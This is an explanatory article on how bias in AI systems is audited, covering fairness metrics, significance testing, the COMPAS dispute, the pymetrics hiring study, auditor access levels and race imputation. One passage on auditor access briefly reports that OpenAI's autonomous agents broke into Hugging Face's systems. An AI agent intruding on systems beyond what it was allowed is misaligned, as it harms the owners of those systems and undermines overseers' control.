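# How bias in AI systems is detected and audited, and what access and expertise this takes

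## What AI bias is, and what an auditor may be allowed to see

AI bias is a systematic difference in how an AI system treats or describes groups of people, of a kind that law or ethics may condemn. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use AI systems to score and sort people, and chatbots write about people. An audit is a structured check of such a system against a stated expectation, meant to let others hold someone to account for the result. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit alone doesn't secure accountability, because regulators, courts or citizens' groups still have to understand and use the information it produces. The quality of that information depends heavily on what the auditor could see, and the provider (the company or public body that runs the system) controls most of that.

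(Statisticians also call an estimate biased when it errs in one direction on average. A delivery forecast that always runs two hours early is biased in their sense and wrongs no group.)

### How a model reaches a decision

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record shows whether the borrower repaid, along with facts such as income, debts, years in the current job and postcode. Training software predicts the outcome of each loan using a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It compares the predictions with what happened, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this until the predictions stop improving. The formula with its final weights is the model.

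For a new applicant, the model computes a score, say 0.74, which the bank reads as a 74% chance of repayment. The bank then uses a threshold to turn the score into a decision. If a repaid loan earns the bank $3,000 and a default costs it $7,000, expected gains and losses balance at a score of 0.70, so the bank approves everyone above that. Moving the threshold changes who gets a loan without changing the model.

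A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, also learns from examples, but the examples are text and the task is to predict what comes next. It answers a question by producing one fragment of text after another. Often there is no score, no threshold and no single right answer to compare its output with. A recruiter can make a language model work more like the bank's system by asking it to rate a CV from one to ten, but rewording the request slightly may produce a different number.

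### Three things that go by the name of bias

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the bank, and it approves 600 from group A (60%) and 450 from group B (45%). That is bias in the sense of *unequal outcomes*, and an auditor needs only the decisions and the group labels to see it.

*Unequal errors* are a separate kind of bias. Suppose 700 of the applicants in group A would have repaid, and 600 of those in group B. The bank approved 560 of the 700 and 390 of the 600, so it turned away 20% of the good borrowers in group A and 35% in group B. If the bank equalized the approval rates by approving another 150 refused applicants from group B at random, it would still turn away about 25% of that group's good borrowers, compared with 20% in group A. Unequal errors are also harder to audit than unequal outcomes, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused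 would have repaid.

COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, was the subject of a well-known dispute over how to measure bias. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes how the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false alarms that disadvantaged Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Both sides used the same data but applied different formulas for fairness, of which there are many.

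Bias in the third sense, *stereotyped content*, can occur without any decision being made. Suppose the bank's chatbot drafts letters about household budgeting to women and letters about investment to men. The chatbot isn't deciding who gets a loan, so there is no approval rate to compare. Translation systems have also produced stereotyped content. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and when translating it into English, the systems have tended to choose the one that fits the stereotype of the person's occupation.

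In the loan example, trouble can come in at four points:

- **The data.** For years the bank lent to few people in group B, so the records hold few examples of them and the model predicts their repayment badly. The result is unequal errors. If the chatbot learned from text full of stereotypes, it will reproduce them.
- **The prediction target.** The bank wants to predict default but trains the model on "missed a payment". If its staff recorded late payments more strictly in group B's neighbourhoods, the model will overstate that group's risk, however many records there are, and approvals will fall.
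- **The model.** Short spells in a job may signal risk in group A and nothing much in group B, where seasonal work is common. A formula too simple to capture the difference will follow the larger group, and errors in the smaller one will rise.
- **The use of the output.** Branch managers overrule refusals for customers they know, most of whom belong to group A. Outcomes diverge even if every score was sound. Likewise, a stereotyped draft does its harm when staff post it unread.

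NIST, the US standards agency, sorts AI bias into systemic, statistical and human. The example has all three: a history of unequal lending (systemic), a small sample (statistical) and favouritism by managers (human). An auditor who tested only the model would miss the favouritism.

### Protected attributes and proxies

Differences between groups matter legally only when they involve a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law forbids certain differences in treatment. The Stanford MS&E 125 course notes *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* list the US protected attributes as race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, and add that the exact list depends on the statute.

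Deleting a protected attribute before training usually fails to remove bias, because other features, such as a name or a postcode, carry information about it. These features are called proxies. Many proxies together can identify a person's group even when each carries little information. If two groups are of equal size and a feature's average differs between them by only a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), guessing a person's group from that feature succeeds about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 100 such features, each following a bell curve and independent of the others, the success rate is 84%. With 400 it is nearly 98%. Training adjusts the model to reduce its error, so if group membership helped to predict the recorded outcome, the model can recover it from the remaining features without anyone intending it.

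Deleting the proxies as well is an imperfect solution because many of them are relevant to the decision. An applicant's years in a job may correlate with sex and also help predict repayment. Deletion can even create a disparity. According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, women in the COMPAS data reoffended less than men with the same score, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk.

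### Different treatment and unequal effects

Suppose two people with the same income, debts and job history apply for a loan, and the bank refuses only the one from group B. US lawyers call this unequal treatment of like cases disparate treatment. Now suppose the bank makes no loans below $20,000 to anyone, and people in group B mostly ask for less. The rule is neutral on its face but its effect is unequal, which lawyers call disparate impact. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* applies the distinction to algorithms and notes that reducing disparate impact can involve disparate treatment, since a designer can equalise outcomes by deliberately treating the groups differently, for instance with a lower threshold for group B.

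Different treatment and unequal effect require different evidence. To show different treatment, an auditor needs similar cases, such as a pair of applications that differ only in a signal of the protected attribute, or code or records showing that the provider used the attribute. A gap in approval rates alone is not enough, because the applicants may differ in other ways. To show an unequal effect, the auditor needs the decisions on many people, sorted by group, and must then consider whether the practice is justified. Disparate-impact liability covers lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business reason (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

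Whether an unequal effect breaks the law now depends a good deal on where it occurs and who is enforcing the law, so the same table of approval rates may concern a state regulator but not a federal one. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, describes a US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that removed the "effects test" from federal credit regulation on July 21, 2026. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey still have strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the federal change.

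### What the auditor can see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took the terms "black-box" and "white-box" from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for everything that surrounds the model. White-box access involves activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input, and gradients, which measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly.

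| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can do | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing else | Run test cases; search for inputs that cause failures | Send invented applications and record the approvals |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the power to alter them | Trace how the model arrives at an output; use gradients to find failures faster; train the model further to expose dormant behaviour | Look for an internal signal of group membership, change it, and see if the score moves |
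| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal tests, deployment records | Judge the data and methods; learn what the provider's own tests found; aim later tests better | Discover that "missed a payment" stood in for default |

These three kinds of access can't be ranked from least to most, because an auditor who has every document but cannot query the model cannot test it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the same training data can yield many different models, some fairer than others, so an auditor can't tell from the data alone how the released model behaves. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every part.

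Auditors may also get intermediate levels of access. A provider may reveal the probabilities behind a model's answer but none of its inner workings, or may let an auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. Casper and colleagues call the latter "de facto white-box" access.

Researchers do not yet use these terms consistently. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) follows the three-way division in the table, but *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access, so it is worth checking what the auditor had access to in any "white-box audit". Researchers also disagree about how much access is enough. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that data and computing power mattered more than model access for estimating a gap between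 groups, while *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports bias that a standard black-box test missed.

### Who does the auditing

Internal auditors work for the provider. Hired auditors are independent parties under contract to the provider, and the contract usually sets the scope of their work. Independent outsiders, such as regulators, journalists, academics and non-profit groups, are not hired by the provider and sometimes test its systems without telling it.

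Auditors who are more independent of the developer tend to get less access. According to the survey by Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties get a limited view, and outside researchers and ordinary users have only black-box access. Regulators are the exception, since they may see documents, logs or the model itself. Diakopoulos doubts that a check by the product's own team, the least independent kind, should be called an audit, and suggests "evaluation" or "assurance" instead.

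Even an invited outsider may see little. After OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions, all agreed beforehand, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. That case concerned security, but a provider could offer a bias auditor the same terms.

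### Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose the auditor of the bank sees just 40 applications from each group, with 24 approvals in group A and 18 in group B. The approval rates are again 60% and 45%. But if the bank treated both groups alike, samples this small would still show a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about 22 times in 100. With 1,000 applications from each group, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a billion times.

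This is the idea behind statistical significance. The auditor starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference between the groups. A result is significant if it would be rare under that hypothesis, which by convention often means less than 5 times in 100. A confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of plausible sizes for the gap. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. For the large sample, the interval runs from about 11 to 19 percentage points. For the small one, it runs from 7 points in group B's favour to 37 points in group A's, so the auditor learns very little from it.

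A statistically significant gap between groups can be too small to matter. With a million applicants in each group, a gap of half a percentage point would be significant. An auditor who makes twenty comparisons at the 5% significance level will also get one false alarm on average, even if the system treats every group equally.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and its rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant". Cen and Alur object that a test can reject the presumption of no bias but can never confirm it, so an employer with a fair tool might keep supplying data without ever reaching significance. If a tool counts as compliant until someone proves otherwise, the employer also has an incentive to hand over as little data as possible.

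Cen and Alur show that a test can instead presume the tool is biased until the data rule out a gap above some tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is five percentage points. With 1,000 applicants in each group and approval rates near one half, the confidence interval extends a little over four points either side of the measured gap, so a bank could rule out a gap above five points only if its measured gap were close to zero. With 40 applicants in each group, it could not do so even if the measured gap were zero.

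## Comparing recorded outcomes between groups

The simplest bias audit compares what a system decided about one group with what it decided about another. It takes only a table of decisions and group labels, with one row per person, and a spreadsheet can handle the arithmetic. Some measures need another column showing what happened later, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. The hard part is choosing what to compare, because two competent auditors who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts from the same table.

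### Choosing the decision, the cutoff and the groups

The auditor first chooses which decision to examine. A bank might screen applications with a model, send those that pass to a loan officer and then set an interest rate, and a gap between groups can open at any of these stages. The auditor should count the model's recommendations when judging the model, but the loans granted when judging the bank. The auditor also has to decide who counts as an applicant, because including people who abandoned the form halfway changes the approval rates.

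Many systems produce a score and leave the decision to someone else, so the auditor also has to pick a cutoff, and that choice can reverse the result. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two groups whose scores have the same average but a different spread. Suppose both groups' scores follow a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 6 in group A and 14 in group B. With a cutoff of 50, half of each group passes. With a cutoff of 60, 5% of group A and 24% of group B pass. With a cutoff of 42, 91% of group A and 72% of group B pass, so group B is now worse off.

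Filippi and colleagues, who worked for the audit company Holistic AI, studied 77,460 real candidates whom a recruitment company had scored with ten models. They checked each model for disparities by sex and by ethnicity, using both the recruitment company's own cutoff and the median score, which New York City's audit rules use. The two cutoffs led to different conclusions in 4 of the 20 cases, and in 3 of those 4, a disparity appeared only with the company's own cutoff. If an employer has a cutoff, the auditor should use it.

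The auditor next chooses which groups to compare, such as men with women or Black women with white men. This requires records of who belongs to which group, and that information is often missing. The auditor should also write down the metric, the test and the largest tolerable gap before computing anything. An auditor who looks at the results first can keep trying cutoffs, time periods and groupings until one gives the desired answer.

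### The formulas

Call the more selected group 1 and the other group 2.

- Selection rate: s = people selected ÷ people who applied
- Demographic parity gap: s₁ − s₂
- Impact ratio: s₂ ÷ s₁

The bank in the earlier example has selection rates of 0.60 and 0.45, so the gap is 15 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.75.

The gap and the ratio can give different impressions. If one employer selects 10% of group A and 5% of group B, and another selects 95% and 90%, the gap is 5 percentage points for both, but the impact ratio is 0.50 for the first and 0.95 for the second. The ratio of selection rates makes it easy to overlook that the second employer rejects group B twice as often as group A (10% against 5%).

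The usual significance test is the pooled two-proportion z-test. It starts from the assumption that both groups face the same selection rate, and estimates that rate by merging them:

p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. The square root is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce, and z is the observed gap as a multiple of that size. If the groups face the same rate, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 times in 100. For the bank, p is 0.525, the square root is 0.022 and z is about 6.7. With the same approval rates but only 40 applicants from each group, z is about 1.3.

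US employment practice combines the ratio with the test. Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 means the difference between groups is large enough to matter in practice. If z is also at least 1.96, the selection process has adverse impact. By this standard, the bank has adverse impact with 1,000 applicants per group but not with 40, although the ratio is 0.75 in both cases.

### One job at a time

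Suppose a company sells screening software, and employers use it to fill two jobs. Each job attracts 100 applicants from each group.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67, against group B | 2.8 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67, against group A | 2.8 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 | 0 |

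Each job has adverse impact, but the pooled figures show perfect equality. The result in the second row does not help someone from group B who wanted job 1.

Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose job 1 accepts 80% of its applicants and job 2 accepts 20%, regardless of group. If 80 of 100 people in group A apply for job 1 and 20 for job 2, and group B does the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 68% and 32%. The impact ratio is 0.47, though group membership did not affect any decision. It is therefore safest to audit each job separately, since all its applicants face the same rule.

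### The pymetrics study

The best evidence on pooling comes from real hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. The average position draws 2,404 applications, so employers probably reject most of the others without looking at their applications.

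Researchers at pymetrics had found no adverse impact in the company's pooled results, and Bommasani and colleagues confirmed this. Black applicants had the lowest pooled selection rate, at 90% of the rate for white applicants, who had the highest. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | With adverse impact, uncorrected | With adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications sent to the corrected set |
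|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

So 10.62% of the positions tested had adverse impact against Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If these positions had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The figure for Asian applicants is 29,320. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives 26% as a share of Black *applicants*. In the paper it is a share of their applications.)

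The tenth of positions that failed the test received a quarter of the applications. This is probably in part because having more applicants gives the test more data, which makes a disparity more likely to reach significance. Some of the smaller positions may have passed only because they had too few applicants.

The "corrected" column accounts for the number of tests. At the 5% level, 772 tests would produce about 39 false alarms by chance alone. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor flags. The auditor computes a p-value for each test, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if chance were the only cause. The auditor then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k, out of m tests, with a limit of 0.05 × k/m. The auditor finds the highest rank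 at which the p-value is at or below this limit, and flags that result and every one ranked before it.

If five positions have p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.300, their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last within its limit, so the auditor flags the first three positions. An uncorrected test would flag four. In the pymetrics data, the correction cut the number of positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. If the 5% bound holds for those 82, at most about four are likely to be false alarms. The uncorrected count is still useful to a regulator choosing whom to investigate, who can tolerate more false alarms than a researcher estimating how common the problem is.

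The study also found that some people were rejected everywhere they applied, which an audit of a single employer could not show. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none, though that was only about 21 people. At every number of applications, such blanket rejection was more common than it would be if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and there the rate of blanket rejection matched what independent decisions would produce. A comparison between groups could also miss people who are rejected everywhere, because they need not share a protected attribute.

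### What the access allowed, and what it left out

The researchers got these records through a contract that gave pymetrics 30 days to review each manuscript and remove confidential information, but no power to edit or veto the findings. If the findings were negative, the company could start fixing the problem and have the publication describe its efforts. The researchers could not pass the data to anyone else. Their access ended on December 31, 2025, and they had to delete the data within 24 hours. Anyone who wants to check the calculations on the same records therefore needs a new agreement with the company.

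These terms were better than most outside auditors get, but the data still had large gaps. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. As a result, Bommasani and colleagues missed some affected applicants and could not test positions with too few reports, so they expect their figures to understate the total adverse impact. The records end before employers made their final choices, so they don't show who was hired, and they contain no independent measure of who would have done the job well. They also cover only one company's games in 2018–2022, so the percentages may not apply to a tool that reads CVs.

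These results occurred even though pymetrics aims to remove bias from each model before release. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and found that all were trained with a constraint meant to do this. One possible explanation for the results is that applicants for a particular job differ from the people in the company's test data. If so, a check before release can't replace an audit of outcomes afterwards.

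### Counting mistakes as well as decisions

Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were right. To check that, the auditor needs to know the actual outcomes and define which prediction counts as "positive". For the bank, we count approval as positive, since it amounts to predicting repayment. The measures for the earlier example are as follows.

| Measure | Meaning at the bank | Group A | Group B |
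|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | Good borrowers whom the bank refused | 140 of 700 (20%) | 210 of 600 (35%) |
| False positive rate | Bad borrowers whom the bank approved | 40 of 300 (13%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| Predictive value | Approved borrowers who repaid | 560 of 600 (93%) | 390 of 450 (87%) |

A critic and the bank can use correct figures to argue opposite things. The critic can point to the first row and accuse the bank of turning away good borrowers from group B. The bank can point to the last row and reply that it was, if anything, too generous to group B, since the people it approved there repaid less often.

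Calibration extends the idea of predictive value to the whole range of scores. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed rate of the outcome, so that 74% of applicants who score 0.74 repay. It is calibrated *between groups* if this is true in both group A and group B. The auditor can check by sorting people into score bands and comparing the groups' repayment rates within each band.

All these measures depend on recorded outcomes. A bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its false negative rate is partly a guess. In criminal justice, the record usually shows new arrests, so it misses people who reoffend without getting caught. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, the recorded reoffending rates will differ even if people in both places reoffend equally often.

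### COMPAS and the arithmetic of unequal base rates

The COMPAS dispute, which began in 2016, was over which of these measures to use. A false positive in this case is a defendant who the tool predicted would reoffend but who did not. ProPublica reported a false positive rate of 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, which was also broadly true.

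The two findings are compatible because the groups had different base rates. The base rate, b, is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, in this case recorded reoffending. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that ties the error rates to it. The derivation takes three steps. In a group of N people:

1. bN people reoffend. The tool catches all but the false negatives, so it correctly flags bN × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate.
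2. The predictive value, PV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PV)/PV wrong ones, which makes bN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PV)/PV false positives.
3. The false positive rate, FPR, divides these by the (1 − b)N people who did not reoffend.

The N cancels, leaving:

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PV)/PV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates of reoffending are 0.5 and 0.3, and it has a predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them, along with 150 of the 500 who don't, so the false positive rate is 30%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 210 of them, along with 90 of the 700 who don't, so the false positive rate is about 13%. People who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in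 the first group, even though flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

A designer who wanted equal false positive rates would have to give something up:

- To bring the first group down to 13% with the same predictive value, the tool would have to miss 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%.
- To bring the second group up to 30% with the same false negative rate, the tool would have to flag 210 harmless people there instead of 90. Its predictive value in that group would fall from 70% to 50%.

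At least one of the three measures has to differ between the groups unless the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly. More data or a better model can reduce the errors, but the auditor still has to decide which measure matters most.

The argument for equal false positive rates is that people who are wrongly flagged did nothing to deserve it, and their group shouldn't make it more likely. But the rate also depends on who else is in the group. If the police start bringing in 500 more people from the first group for trivial matters, and the tool flags none of them and none reoffend, the false positive rate falls from 30% to 15%, though no one's score has changed. Predictive value has a related weakness because it averages over everyone the tool flagged, from borderline cases to near certainties. Equal predictive value also takes the recorded base rates at face value. Someone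 who believes that the records mostly reflect unequal policing has little reason to accept a score as fair just because it predicts those records equally well for each group.

### Who chooses the metric

The US federal government chose the metric for employment in 1978, when it issued guidelines containing the four-fifths rule. On December 8, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) also describes the measure as a final rule. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the agency planned for the rescission to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could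 keep applying the guidelines. Employers remain liable for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act. Auditors can still compute an impact ratio, but it will be less certain what a ratio of 0.75 means.

The European Union is leaving much of the choice to providers. Its AI Act sets the goals, and technical standards spell out how to meet them. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. The current version is dated November 2026 and covers bias from both data and design choices, according to a listing by the German standards body DIN (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the draft opened for public comment in October.

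According to Napolitano, the draft acknowledges that no system can do best on every metric at once. A provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk it must choose a metric and justify the choice, and it must fix its error tolerances before testing. It records all this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation. The provider has to show that the system is acceptable, as in the test Cen and Alur describe.

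Fixing the tolerances in advance stops a provider from changing them after seeing the results, but the provider can still choose a flattering metric at the outset. The bank in the example could choose predictive value, find that by this measure it was generous to group B, and never report that it refused 35% of that group's good borrowers. The people best placed to object won't see the choice, since the profile passes only between providers and authorities, and most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The draft also requires tests of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing real-world outcomes, so an employer could meet the requirement without anyone comparing who got the jobs.

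There may be little time left to change this. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies decided in October 2025 to speed up key AI standards from the committee responsible for this draft. They can publish a standard without the usual formal vote if the vote at the public enquiry stage is favourable.

### Small and intersecting groups

A significance test can miss a serious disparity when a group is small. Suppose an employer selects 60% of applicants from group A and 48% from group B in the long run, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. The auditor needs about 270 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. With only 30 from each group and selection rates near one half, the observed gap would have to reach about 25 percentage points to be significant.

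The problem gets worse when the auditor combines attributes, because there are more groups and fewer people in each. But an audit that leaves out the combinations can miss a lot of adverse impact. In the pymetrics data, an audit by sex alone would have found that only 0.56% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women. When each combination of race and sex is compared with the most selected one, the figure is 43.84% for Black women and 35.43% for Black men, both well above the 25.87% for Black applicants as a whole.

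Some of that rise may come from the impact ratio comparing each group with the most selected group, because the more groups there are, the more likely it is that one of them did unusually well by luck. For example, white applicants' selection rate was about 58% whether or not Bommasani and colleagues split them by sex. But their average impact ratio was 0.96 before the split and 0.91 to 0.92 after it, because the rate they were compared with was higher after the split.

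When groups are very small, chance alone can produce differences that look like discrimination. If eight groups of 30 applicants each have a true selection rate of 50%, the highest observed rate will average about 63% and the lowest about 37%, an impact ratio of roughly 0.6. A z-test that treats those two groups as if they had been chosen in advance would find a significant difference about half the time. An auditor can guard against this by naming the comparison group beforehand, correcting for the number of comparisons, or combining several years of records for the same job, provided the model didn't change in between. If the groups are still too small, reporting the confidence interval is better than calling the result a pass.

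### What a disparity leaves open

Even when an audit is sound and the gap is real, the auditor doesn't know why the gap exists. The same gap can come from the training data, the prediction target, the model, the staff who use its output, or a difference between the applicants.

A common next step is to compare people in similar circumstances. Suppose the bank approves 70% of high earners and 40% of everyone else, regardless of group. If two thirds of group A's applicants are high earners but only one sixth of group B's are, the overall approval rates are 60% for group A and 45% for group B. The 15-point gap disappears when the auditor compares applicants within the same income category.

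Whether the vanishing gap clears the bank depends on which factor the auditor adjusted for. Income is clearly relevant to repaying a loan, though a court might still ask whether the bank could have used a rule with less unequal effects. If the factor were instead "no missed payments on record", and staff had recorded late payments more strictly in group B's neighbourhoods, the same arithmetic would make the gap vanish, but the adjustment would hide bias because the records themselves are biased. An adjustment can also leave a gap that wrongly suggests bias if the bank used relevant information that is missing from the auditor's table.

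Equal approval rates don't rule out bias. If group B's applicants were better qualified and the bank approved 60% of both groups, it may have held group B to a higher standard.

An investigation by the campaign group Global Witness found that in France, Facebook showed job advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the listings did not target either sex. Meta, Facebook's owner, attributed the gap to its algorithm looking for the people most interested, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. According to Napolitano, the French equalities regulator and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights both found the practice discriminatory anyway. They could not decide from the percentages whether to accept Meta's defence, because that required a legal judgement about what may justify such a gap.

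Bommasani and colleagues limit their own findings in the same way. Adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation and can serve as evidence in court, but it doesn't by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. To go further, they would have needed to know whether a less discriminatory model could have met the same business need, which would have required seeing how pymetrics developed its models. US investigators have long used workforce statistics in a similar way, to decide where to look. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the EEOC has voted to stop collecting these statistics each year from large companies, which will leave investigators with less data.

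## Auditing when protected attributes were not recorded

Providers often lack the group labels needed to compare outcomes, as pymetrics did for most of its applicants. The auditor can try to fill in the missing labels, but some will be wrong. These errors can make a real disparity look smaller or larger than it is, or make the disadvantaged group look like the favoured one.

### Why the labels are missing

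The law sometimes prevents organizations from recording protected attributes. US lenders must collect race and ethnicity from mortgage applicants but generally may not do so for other loans, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. The restriction was originally meant to stop lenders from using the information to discriminate, according to Dong and Wang (2026) in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*. It also makes discrimination harder to detect. France and many other European countries collect no racial statistics under a policy of race-blindness.

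In other cases, nobody asked people for their protected attributes, or people chose not to answer. Bommasani and colleagues report that employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data from their applicants. Many people hesitate to tell a large institution about their sexual orientation, for example, so those who do may not be typical.

### Asking, linking and looking

The most direct remedy is a survey, but whether people answer may depend on the decision they received. The bank in the earlier example approved 450 of 1,000 applicants from group B. If 60% of those 450 answer the survey but only 30% of the 550 rejected applicants do, the auditor sees 270 approvals among 435 respondents, or 62%. If half of group A's applicants answer regardless of outcome, their measured approval rate stays at 60% and the 15-point gap disappears. A warning sign is that the bank approved 61%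 of the respondents but only 52.5% of all applicants.

Auditors can also link the provider's records to a dataset that has the missing attributes. Six US states record self-reported race in their voter files, and *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) uses these files to study more than 38 million voters. An auditor could match a bank's customers to such a file by name and address. This would leave out anyone who isn't registered or has moved, and the bank would have to share its customers' names.

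People can also label others from their photographs or names. These labels measure how a person appears to others, which may differ from how they identify. Whether an auditor needs perceived or self-identified attributes depends on the harm. Dong and Wang note that perceived race matters for racial profiling and self-identified race for health statistics. They conclude that gender inferred from a face or name can validly measure discrimination against women, but it can't capture discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, and mislabelling harms them. They would allow gender inference only when no other reasonable method would bring the same benefit.

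### Inferring race from surname and neighbourhood

The standard statistical method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from the racial make-up of people with a given surname and updates this using the person's address:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) ]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in neighbourhood g. The sum on the right covers every group r′, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

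Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and half to group B. Suppose also that 0.1% of group A lives in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with 0.4% of group B. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is:

(0.5 × 0.004) ÷ (0.5 × 0.004 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.8

An auditor can easily put the neighbourhood's own racial make-up into the formula by mistake. If group A has 1,000,000 members and group B has 250,000, each group has 1,000 people in this neighbourhood, an even split. The estimate is still 80%, because the surname shares already reflect the sizes of the groups.

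BISG assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, which is false if relatives with the same surname live near each other. A variant called BIFSG adds first names and makes the same assumption about them. Both need tables of names by race, which few countries have. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a version that needs only lists of names associated with each group.

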